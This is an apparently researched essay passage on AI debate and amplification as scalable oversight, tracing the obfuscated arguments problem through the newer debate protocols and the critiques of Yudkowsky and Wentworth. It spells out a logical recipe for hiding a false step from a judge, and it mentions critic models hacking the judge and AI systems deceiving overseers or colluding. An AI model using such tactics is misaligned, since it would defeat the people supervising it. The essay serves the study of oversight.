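The description of debate research as engineering fits OpenAI's work in 2019 and 2020 well. The team ran debates and, when they worked, tried harder to break them. If a debate failed, the team stated the problem as precisely as it could, changed the rules and started again. It eventually stopped repeating this cycle. Barnes told Filan that changing the rules had dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but that obfuscated arguments needed "a completely different approach". She had stopped working on debate by then, and Christiano was developing an alternative in which people assess the general rules a model has learned from its data.

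Other researchers later went back to changing the protocol. Barnes stopped trying to do so too early if the protocols of 2024 and 2025 solve the problem, but she was right if they work only by assuming that the hard cases don't arise.

Irving told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that debate in its most general sense is "just the idea of having models that are critiquing themselves". Irving was fairly confident that models would do this and less confident about the details. That claim is so broad that no failed protocol could count against it, and it could come true without people being able to supervise anything. The critics that hacked the judge in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment would fit Irving's description.

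Irving's position in the interview was more demanding than that phrase suggests, though. He allowed many more kinds of protocol without making success any easier. He said most of the major uncertainties remained because he had not yet built the full system. He rejected one part of the 2018 design outright, the judge who stays silent until the end. He wanted honesty to be the winning strategy, and said he would not feel safe if a malicious debater failed only because it understood people poorly.

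Engineers can change a design as often as necessary, provided the specification stays the same. If they narrow the specification after every failure, some version will eventually pass, but passing will mean very little. By this standard, the history of debate is mixed. Researchers first hoped it would work for any argument whose steps people can follow. Barnes and Christiano narrowed this to arguments that are small, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. Bowman's version covers what a judge can fully understand. The 2025 protocol requires stability, and UK AISI writes in its own list of open problems that most computations in practice will have at least one unstable point.

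The researchers made these reductions openly, and each left a claim that could still be proved wrong. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments within the reduced range, and supervising such decisions was much of the reason for the research. A protocol that worked on everything else would be a real achievement but would still leave the original problem unsolved. How much of the problem remained would depend on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

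It also matters whether a repair defeats a whole class of strategies. Barnes wanted principled arguments that a rule does this, because more capable AI systems may break a protocol that people have failed to break. Cross-examination comes fairly close to meeting this standard, but the word limit on critiques in the 2026 experiment does not, because it gives no reason to think that short critiques can't mislead.

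Finally, engineers need some idea of when to abandon an approach. The OpenAI team had one, but UK AISI's agenda lists the problems to solve and not the result that would make the team give up on debate. In 2026 Irving helped launch Resolution, a research organisation that he describes as working on a portfolio of bets on the safety of superintelligence. Pfau, a colleague of Irving's, says its aims include finding evidence of obstacles as well as making progress. Researchers who had lost some confidence in one approach might spread their effort across several, but a new organisation might do the same for other reasons.

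## The case that the setbacks are signs of a hard alignment world

Some critics think that debate and amplification run into trouble because overseeing a much smarter system is extremely hard, and that better protocols will not change this. In other words, they believe we live in a hard alignment world. Their case contains three charges that are easy to confuse:

1. The methods fail for a deep reason, which new versions will share.
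2. The researchers should have lost more confidence than they did.
3. The agenda is framed so that no result could count against it.

Each charge can be true when the other two are false. A team could test its methods fairly and lower its confidence after every failure, but still face a problem too hard for it. Another team could be overconfident and ignore four bad results, but have a sound method that succeeds on the fifth attempt. And the claim that some protocol will work is almost impossible to refute, even if it is true and its proponents are suitably cautious.

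### Why the parts may not add up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against amplification more than two years before Barnes and Christiano reported obfuscated arguments. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he pointed out that the huge team that amplification relies on might not do good as a whole, even if every member means well. If good people ran a computer program by hand, moving symbols according to rules, none of them would know what the program was doing, and their goodness would not affect it.

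Yudkowsky's test case was a team whose members each work for one day. They know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes calculus to understand. No member has time to understand it. The team could still produce it by mechanically running an AI program, but then no member could tell whether the program was being used for good or ill.

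Paul Christiano, who devised amplification, replied in the same document that he had not claimed aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from specific optimization pressures and hoped to build the whole without introducing them. He saw the rest as a disagreement about how far people can split up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

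The disagreement is partly about how small the pieces of work are. One commenter found it plausible that large teams of scientists working for a week each could match any human intellectual progress, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week.

Obfuscated arguments resemble what Yudkowsky described, because people who examine the pieces do not find what is wrong with the whole. But they do not fully confirm his view, because an obfuscated argument contains a faulty step, whereas every member of the team he described could do their part correctly.

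### Ought's relay experiment

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, lists its experiments on splitting up problems. In one, called relay programming, people took turns of five or ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, each leaving notes in a shared document for the next. A participant told John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, that people spent their turns catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually, the participant said, someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn, and it was usually the same person.

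Wentworth argued in 2022 that ordinary companies had already shown that people are bad at splitting up intellectual problems. For example, a business owner and a lawyer will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law. People have had centuries to solve this problem and strong financial reasons to do so. Production lines split some work well, but an alignment project would have to split nearly all its work, and a single part that couldn't be split could spoil the rest.

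Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that AI systems differ from office workers because copies of one model can share a goal, and a developer can design an elaborate working procedure once and use it for all of them. Wentworth doubted that shared goals would be enough. A persuasive message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something may travel all the way up, even if it is wrong and everyone who passes it on is honest.

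Shah had also expected the relay to fail. Before anyone tried it, he estimated that one of the puzzles would take more than 1,500 people working ten minutes each. He thought they might never solve it unless one of them could solve it alone. The result therefore gives little reason to prefer Wentworth's view to Shah's. A relay with half-hour turns would have been a better test, because Shah was more optimistic about those.

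Another Ought experiment went somewhat better. Each participant saw one step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Together they could detect some invalid arguments, because each of those contained a step that looked implausible.

### Whether people can check what they could not produce

Yudkowsky made a broader case four years later in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that people cannot foresee all the effects of a plan that depends on knowledge they lack, and that if they can foresee all the effects, the system that made the plan is weaker than they are in that field. He also argued that a system can win human approval by deceiving people, and that setting AI systems against each other, as debate does, stops working once they are capable enough to cooperate.

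Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible. He thought people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The difficulty, in his view, is that they have limited time and must succeed the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replied that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also thought debate could work without relying on the AI systems' goals, because training can select for systems that raise compelling objections. He saw no reason to expect AI systems to become superhuman at manipulating people before becoming superhuman at research.

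Selecting for compelling objections is less reassuring after Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, where the critics at first won by hacking the judge.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says he mainly disagrees with Christiano about how easy it is to check solutions. He argues that people cannot safely hand alignment over to AI if their survival depends on even one property that they cannot easily check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises related worries about AI systems that do alignment research.

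A commenter accused Wentworth of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to check while relying on the stronger claim that most of the important ones are. Wentworth replied, correctly, that he did not need the stronger claim. But debate may help people check a property that they could not check unaided. The whole agenda would fail only if every practical protocol left some necessary property unchecked, though that property could differ between protocols.

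### A hard problem, seen from inside the agenda

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He still thinks alignment may be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that developers have seen little evidence to rule this out.

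One of Hubinger's main reasons is the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve. He wrote in 2025 that developers had not yet met this problem, because people could still understand what models were doing, even when there was a lot to read. He recommends more work on scalable oversight, especially on methods that do not need correct answers to check against.

Others who take the problem seriously also see some progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that simple scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that much would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. In the same article, Leike described present work as alignment "on easy mode". *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* calls the supervision of superhuman systems a real, unsolved problem but rejects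 Yudkowsky's degree of pessimism.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood, replied to Hubinger's essay by arguing that developers could proceed in small steps, with each aligned model helping to supervise a slightly more capable one. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's 2022 study of scalable oversight, in which people working with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone.

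A commenter who had worked on a follow-up to that study thought the gain came from people and the model knowing different things. On one of the two tasks, some participants seemed to rely on the model mainly when they were unsure, and those who had longer conversations with it were less likely to answer correctly. If that explanation is right, the gain would disappear once the model knew everything its supervisors knew.

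Hubinger agreed that proceeding by small steps was the main hope. But he expected the gap between one model and the next to grow, and said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch problems directly. Another commenter disputed the growing gap, because a leading index of AI capabilities had been rising at a steady rate. Even with steady steps, the risk accumulates. If each model had a 95% chance of passing alignment on to the next, the chance of alignment lasting through ten steps would be about 60%.

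Neither Hubinger nor Yudkowsky bases his view on the setbacks in debate and weak-to-strong training. Hubinger thinks the hard part has not yet arrived, and *AGI Ruin* does not mention the experiments. Yudkowsky argues there that many problems will appear only in systems capable enough to hide them. If he is right, good results on present models are weak evidence that the methods will keep working. Bad results may also be weak evidence that the methods will fail, since the debaters may just lack skill. The setbacks fit a hard alignment world, but many of them also fit an easier one where the methods are still immature.

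### Whether researchers should have updated more

*AGI Ruin* compares alignment researchers to young scientists who ignore older colleagues' warnings and learn from failure how hard their problem is. Yudkowsky thinks people who can predict this disappointment should lower their expectations now, because the first serious failure of a powerful AI system may leave nobody to learn from it. He also accuses most of the field of choosing problems where it can appear to succeed.

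Christiano agrees that many projects avoid the key difficulties because researchers prefer tractable problems, and that no current plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision. But he thinks people have put too little effort into alignment for their failures to show how hard it is. He also says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that many technical problems feel intractable but are solved after ten years of work.

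How much failed attempts should lower confidence in scalable oversight depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a workable protocol exists, and then five attempts to find one fail. If each attempt had a 20% chance of finding a workable protocol if one exists, their estimate should fall to about 25%. If each had only a 5% chance, it should fall to about 44%. Christiano's point about effort supports the smaller drop, but anyone who relies on it has to accept that each protocol was unlikely to succeed when its designers proposed it.

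Christiano proposed amplification, and his conduct is evidence against the charge. Wentworth says he asked Christiano in 2019 what the fallback plan would be when Ought's experiments failed. Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research, and by 2022 he had largely done so. Wentworth gave him credit for this but was more critical of Ought, which was still trying to make the approach work with better interfaces and help from AI. He also worried that newcomers were taking up the idea without hearing about the failed experiment. The charge therefore applies less to Christiano than to a field where negative results are easily forgotten.

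Hubinger has published numerical estimates, which make it easy to check how his view changed. In early 2024 he put the chance that training on text alone would produce catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%. In the 2025 essay he lowered it to 1–5%, though he was still worried about training models to pursue long-term goals in the world.

### Whether anything could count against the agenda

Yudkowsky and Wentworth each made a complaint that could support the charge that oversight researchers move the goalposts after a failure, though neither they nor Hubinger makes that charge directly. The strongest objection one can build from these complaints is that researchers can always change some part of the scheme, so that every failure is of a version they no longer defend.

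In 2018 Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's proposal had too many "free variables". Christiano's answer to each difficulty seemed to make another one worse, and Yudkowsky could not see a single version that avoided them all. For example, an AI system that imitated a trustworthy person exactly would be as trustworthy as that person, but Yudkowsky thought only a dangerously powerful system could imitate anyone so well. A weaker system would imitate people less exactly, and harmful behaviour could slip in unnoticed.

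Christiano had once suggested training a very large number of predictors and using their disagreements to find the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky objected that a million predictors would make the system a million times slower. Christiano replied that this was only one of several possible approaches, and that he had since become pessimistic about it and more hopeful about tools for inspecting a model's reasoning. He agreed that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

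Christiano also said what would change his mind. His plan needed a way for a smarter overseer to understand what a weaker system was doing, and a way to prevent rare but disastrous failures. If someone persuaded him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed". This answers the charge that nothing could count against the plan, but the test is very hard to meet, because a failed experiment rarely shows that something is impossible. The single complete version that Yudkowsky requested, with every choice fixed at once, would have been easier to judge.

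Wentworth made a harsher complaint. He suggested that the successors to amplification and debate mostly added complications until they no longer resembled human institutions known to work badly. Their supporters could then say that nobody knew whether they would work. Wentworth called his post uncharitable and this passage probably too harsh. The complaint also fits the OpenAI team's rule changes poorly, since each change was meant to address a particular flaw.

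In his 2022 reply, Christiano defends the freedom to change the details. He argues that critics judging whether a line of research will succeed must consider all the ways future researchers might make it work, not just object to one version. He thinks Yudkowsky readily assumes that future AI systems will find some way to cause trouble, but is less willing to assume that future researchers will find a way to stop them. He also complains that Yudkowsky's own predictions mostly concern a later stage of AI, so they can't be assessed.

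Critics can answer that supervisors have a harder task than a hostile AI system, because their protocol must block every way past them and the system needs to find only one. Christiano accepts that people must succeed on the first attempt that really matters, but he expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then.

In the 2018 document, Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, even though the plan was unfinished. He thought it reasonable for a researcher to have ideas about some of the problems and to know which large ones were still unsolved. He said he could not point to any MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI system either.

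## Whether newer debate protocols solve the obfuscated arguments problem

Since 2020, theorists have designed three debate protocols that bear on the obfuscated arguments problem. Their proofs cover arguments that are short enough to write out in full or that still hold despite a few mistakes. Barnes and Christiano had already said in 2020 that debate could still handle both kinds. The problem remains unsolved for long arguments that a single mistake can invalidate.

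### What the 2020 finding took away

Under the 2018 theorem, a weak judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the question, however long that takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a fixed number of turns. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. But it gave them hope that only the debaters' ability, not the judge's weakness, would limit what people could supervise.

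Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur one proof of reasonable length. Arthur checks it in a reasonable time and may flip coins to decide what to check. If the claim is true, some proof must convince him more than two-thirds of the time, and if it is false, every proof must convince him less than a third of the time.

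The practical difference is how long an argument can be. Under the 2018 theorem, the full argument could be exponentially long because the debate followed only one path through it. In MA, somebody has to write the whole argument down. Barnes and Christiano thought this would exclude a lot of expert knowledge. Experts rely on concepts and instincts built up over many cases, and they can be right to be 90% confident in an answer even if they could not, in any reasonable time, justify it in steps a layperson can check.

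### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano included a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. She then argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two claims prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but Bob can't tell which without settling A. If he challenges the first claim, Alice picks another unsettled statement, B. She argues that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If he challenges the second claim, she does the same with a statement C. There are now four claims at the bottom of the argument, and again exactly one is false. In this table, an arrow means "implies":

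| If the facts are | The one false claim is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B → A |
| A false, B false | (B → A) → A |
| A true, C true | C → (A → F) |
| A true, C false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

Each further level doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. At depth 20 there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, claims, so a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the false one. Bob knows there is a flaw, but he can only say that any particular claim has a tiny chance of being the false one.

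The method is less precise in ordinary language. Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She also wants the subclaim to sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes wrote in 2025 that this version may not work for every claim.

A judge can't simply distrust long arguments of this kind, because true ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors are very hard to find. The honest debater says it has factors, and cites a quick test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying which would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step in the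 honest proof must be wrong, but that it is hard to say which.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. Their physics questions were harder. For two of them, they wrote out less than half of each honest argument and already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

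A solution therefore has to stop the false argument from winning (soundness) and let the true one win (completeness). A judge can easily achieve soundness alone by rejecting every long and fragile argument.

### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted in November 2023, avoids the problem by dropping the branching tree. Alice writes out her entire argument, including what she expects a person to say at each step that needs human judgement. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step.

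Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that their debate protocol needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. For a problem that takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million-step argument, that is 20 million steps, give or take a constant factor. Alice cannot hide a flaw, because a person could judge every step and the debaters can predict the verdict, so Bob can go through the whole argument and find the step where her prediction was wrong.

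Their example is a language model that drafts a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. With this protocol, lawyers would produce each training signal by reading a few sentences the second model picked out, instead of the whole draft.

The theorems cover problems whose solutions come with a written justification that people could check in full, given enough patience. These are versions of NP and MA with human judgement added, so the protocol stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano had described. They had pointed out that if the debaters can write out the whole proof, a developer can run a checker over it without an elaborate debate. Doubly-efficient debate improves on that by giving the checker a reason to find mistakes, and it needs a person to judge only one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that these problems are the most important ones for safety, because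 a model that proposes a plan and argues at length that it will work is producing such a justification.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for problems in PSPACE, the number of places in a debate that the judge has to inspect grows only logarithmically with the size of the question. Like the earlier result it extends, this one assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help an honest debater who cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

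### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate brings back the tree but no longer asks Bob to find the false branch. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the moves as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. He can make each estimate on the assumption that the earlier subclaims are true.
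3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new main claim, and they repeat the process until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, the judge compares Bob's estimate for the current claim with what his new estimates for its parts imply. Alice gains points if the two differ in the direction she named, loses points if they differ in the other direction, and keeps the same score if she said Bob was about right. Bob's score is the negative of hers. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes multiply each round, for example from 4 to 16 to 64, so a win in a later round outweighs all of Alice's earlier losses.

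Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick the false one and had a one in ten chance of getting it right. Under the new rules, he gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one that a person can judge and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero whichever way she bets.

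Bob can give each of ten subclaims a 90% probability and still give the main claim 0%. If the first nine subclaims are true, the tenth must be false, and Bob can express this because his estimate for each subclaim can depend on whether the earlier ones are true. The OpenAI team introduced conditional estimates in 2020 to handle a simpler version of this trick.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the revised version of the 2025 paper, prove two guarantees:

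- **Soundness:** whatever Alice does, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from profiting from false answers, on average over the questions. It takes computing power comparable to hers.
- **Completeness:** if Alice tells the truth, knows the answers to her subclaims and has a stable argument, she can secure a minimum score against any Bob.

The soundness proof shows that a strategy of modest size exists for Bob, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. The proof constructs his estimates by correcting them repeatedly until Alice can't tell them from the truth, and each correction requires the right answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that nobody could run this procedure. Training would have to find the strategy by other means. The limit the proof sets on Bob's computing power also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step can have only a few.

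Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones. He thought Alice should not be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can see her reasoning or her context. He expected that a stronger or very different Alice would find arguments Bob could not defend against.

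### Why true arguments have to be stable

An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is fragile. Suppose she has a true argument with 100 steps, all of which have to hold, and Bob gives each step a probability of 99% instead of 100%. If he treats the steps as independent, he gives the conclusion a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. His estimate for the conclusion is then about 63 percentage points too low, but his estimate for each step is only one point too low, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any single step.

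Now suppose she has 99 sound, independent studies, and her conclusion needs only a majority of them. If Bob again puts 99% on each, the probability of the conclusion falls by at most about two points, however he combines his doubts. To bring it down to 37%, he would have to be wrong by an average of about 32 points per study, and Alice could then collect by picking one of his worst estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the second kind of argument stable. In their revised version, a decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of a given size in the subclaims can produce an error at most ρ times as large in the main claim. With d levels, the two guarantees for Alice's expected score are:

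$$\text{truthful, with a stable argument:}\;\; \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{any strategy:}\;\; < \frac{\Pr[\text{her answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

Here η is an error that Bob can make as small as he likes by using more computing power. The first guarantee can fail on a small share of questions, for which Alice lacks answers or a stable argument. The difference between the two scores is Alice's incentive to tell the truth. If errors can grow quickly or the tree is deep, this difference becomes tiny, and a developer has to run many debates to detect it.

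The first version of the theorem was wrong because, according to a footnote in the revision, it defined stability by changes in conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. In the 100-step chain, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that he has no idea which. His overall probability for each step is still off by only one percentage point, but the conclusion's probability is now zero instead of 37%. His conditional estimates move much further, since he gives the last step no chance if the first 99 hold. A definition that allowed only small changes in the conditional estimates would therefore have missed this strategy.

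Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice can build a stable argument whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgement in it. She replaces each judgement with a majority vote over the evidence. In code review, for example, she would supply enough reliable tests that her code is probably right even if Bob doubts any single test.

When Alice makes an argument stable by building it out of independent evidence, somebody has to know that the evidence is independent, since ten studies that share a faulty dataset count as only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is needed for usefulness and not for safety, because an honest Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. They concede that this changes when Alice gets stability from independent evidence. If the pieces of evidence are not independent, the majority vote may give a different answer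 from the original argument, and a person may have no way to check.

### What Barnes, Irving and Pfau disagreed about

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in June 2025, Barnes commented that she was very impressed by the technical work and called the formal treatment a big accomplishment. But she did not think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed the authors would change it in the second version.

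Irving replied that he agreed. The announcement itself had said that the paper does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Irving's colleague Pfau asked Barnes why the result should not count for more. He suggested that she might have already known the problem concerned only completeness, but said the paper should still change the minds of most other people who knew about the problem. Or she might have thought that proving Bob's strategy exists was too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. She wrote that anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

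The 2020 post supports her. In it, Barnes and Christiano described the problem as distinguishing a class of dishonest arguments from honest ones. The abstract of the 2026 revision instead defines it as a dishonest debater's ability to make an honest opponent solve an intractable problem in order to win. The new protocol removes that ability, on average, so the title is fair under this definition but misleading under the older one. Pfau still had a point, because it was not obvious before 2025 that a Bob with limited computing power could stop obfuscated arguments from winning while stable ones still won.

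The July 2026 revision is still titled *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem. The revision also thanks Barnes for probing the stability requirement. The body is more exact than the title. It says that the protocol must reject some true arguments because it cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when they are unstable.

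Barnes saw two ways the rest of the problem might go away. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because most of what the debaters know is supported by short, stable arguments. She suggested that the honest debaters in her own experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find. One, which she credited to Christiano, was translation by a model that has learned a language without any translated examples. Such a model might know what a sentence means but have no argument for it that a person could follow.

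The second was a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. For example, the proof that a primality test works is long, but mathematicians have concepts that let them judge each lemma quickly. They have no such concepts for claims about where the factors of a huge number lie. A protocol that could detect this difference could accept some long and fragile arguments. Barnes noted that it would still miss anything a model knows but can't support with an argument humans understand.

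Pfau proposed a way to measure how common stable arguments are. The debaters would see a textbook proof and argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, in front of a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

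### A better protocol, and a proof of its limits

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either pick a subclaim to debate further or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie by checking one of the papers she listed at random. But if she says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one false entry would be enough to overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can win the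 debate by pointing this out.

The number four in this example is the argument's sensitivity, which Li and colleagues show is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate. If each of the argument's d levels has sensitivity ρ, the probability that Bob catches a lie in one debate is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about one in 1,000, so a developer would need a few thousand debates to be fairly sure of catching a lie. The full tree would have 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, final claims.

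The guarantees are also stronger than those of 2025. They hold for each question, not just on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this independence to make training more stable.

They then prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better under the same assumptions. If the best way of breaking up a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flaw reliably. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that a protocol can use people's verdicts but not information about how they reach them. All earlier theoretical work on debate made the same assumption.

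In the argument from the logic recipe, each step needs both of its parts to be true, so ρ in this result is 2. With 20 levels, ρ^d is 1,048,576, which is the number of claims at the bottom of the tree, so debate would save no work compared with checking them all. Barnes and Christiano suggested in 2020 that people may be able to trust an argument only if they could find its flaws by exploring it at random. Li and colleagues have come close to proving that claim for this model of debate.

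| Protocol | What Bob has to do | True arguments that can win |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Pick the false branch | Any in PSPACE, if the debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Find the wrong step in a complete written argument | Those short enough for Alice to write out |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Give a probability for each subclaim | Stable ones whose subclaims Alice can answer |
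| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | Sample a subclaim, or show that the argument is too sensitive | The same stable ones |

Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption. Barnes's second hope fits this conclusion because it relies on what the debaters know about where a flaw could be. The lower bound does not rule out using that knowledge.

### One attempt to train the protocol

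A theorem about the best strategies in a game does not guarantee that training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026), two students at Harvard, tried to train prover-estimator debate with real language models. They published in June 2026, before the corrected theorem and the newer protocol came out.

Guan and Hou had models debate answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. Two much stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated Bob every round so that its probabilities would match the judge's verdicts, and they updated Alice every fifth round by reinforcement learning.

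Neither model, Alice or Bob, learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from a later run with a three-billion-parameter model, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. A run with an eight-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 rounds and did not clearly do better.

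Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents settle into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or carry no information. The claim about exploitation is hard to reconcile with how little Alice changed. They also call the failure structural and not merely a matter of scale, but list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. The experiment can't distinguish a structural failure from one caused by scale. It would probably have turned out the same way even if the protocol worked perfectly with capable models, so by Mayo's standard it is weak evidence against the protocol.

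Guan and Hou acknowledge that their results are not evidence about obfuscation and say they should not count as a refutation. They kept the debates shallow, built no set of arguments with hidden flaws, and did not measure whether Alice concealed any. Google DeepMind's debate training from the same year doesn't provide that evidence either, because its debates had no recursion.

The experiment does raise one problem that applies at any scale, which is that training may not produce a good Bob. Guan and Hou made Bob's task easier than the protocol does by training him directly on the judge's verdicts about subclaims, and he still did not learn to give good probabilities. The 2025 proof shows only that a good Bob exists, so its practical value depends on whether training can produce one. Guan and Hou suggest training Bob alone first, until his probabilities are reliable, and testing obfuscation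 only once the rest of the training is stable.

### What the protocols solved and what they assumed

The new protocols do well on the two most important of the five tests for a fair revision. First, the theorists admitted the original failure. The 2024 and 2025 papers both say that earlier work assumed too much computing power, and the revision reports the error in its own first theorem. Second, they made claims that could fail. A theorem can fail because of a mistake in its proof, as happened here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also predict that developers will be able to tell from Alice's average score whether training has worked, which an experiment with capable models could test.

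The June 2025 announcement already stated the main limitation, that the protocol assumes stability, and left open how often that assumption holds.

The revision does worst on keeping the old standard. In 2020 the aim was to learn anything a model knows, provided the model could find the answer efficiently. By that standard, a protocol fails if it rejects a true argument because the argument is fragile. In the newer papers, the same rejection counts as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a plan. But a model in training would learn that answers resting on fragile arguments get no reward, even when they are correct, and the developer would be no closer to supervising the decisions that depend on those answers.

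Anyone who says that these protocols solve the obfuscated arguments problem is therefore moving the goalpost, though the theorists mostly avoid making that claim outside the title. They solved the case where a false argument wins because nobody can find its flaw, but assumed away the case where a true argument is just as fragile, as both they and Barnes have said publicly.

There is little evidence on whether anyone's confidence changed. Barnes did not think the 2025 result justified a large update and Pfau thought it did for most people, but neither gave a figure. The 2026 lower bound is a better reason to update than either protocol, because it applies to every design that treats human judgement as a black box. It should lower confidence that another protocol of the same kind will work for long, fragile arguments, and theorists now know that the black-box assumption is the one to drop.

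## Whether debate experiments changed their measure of success

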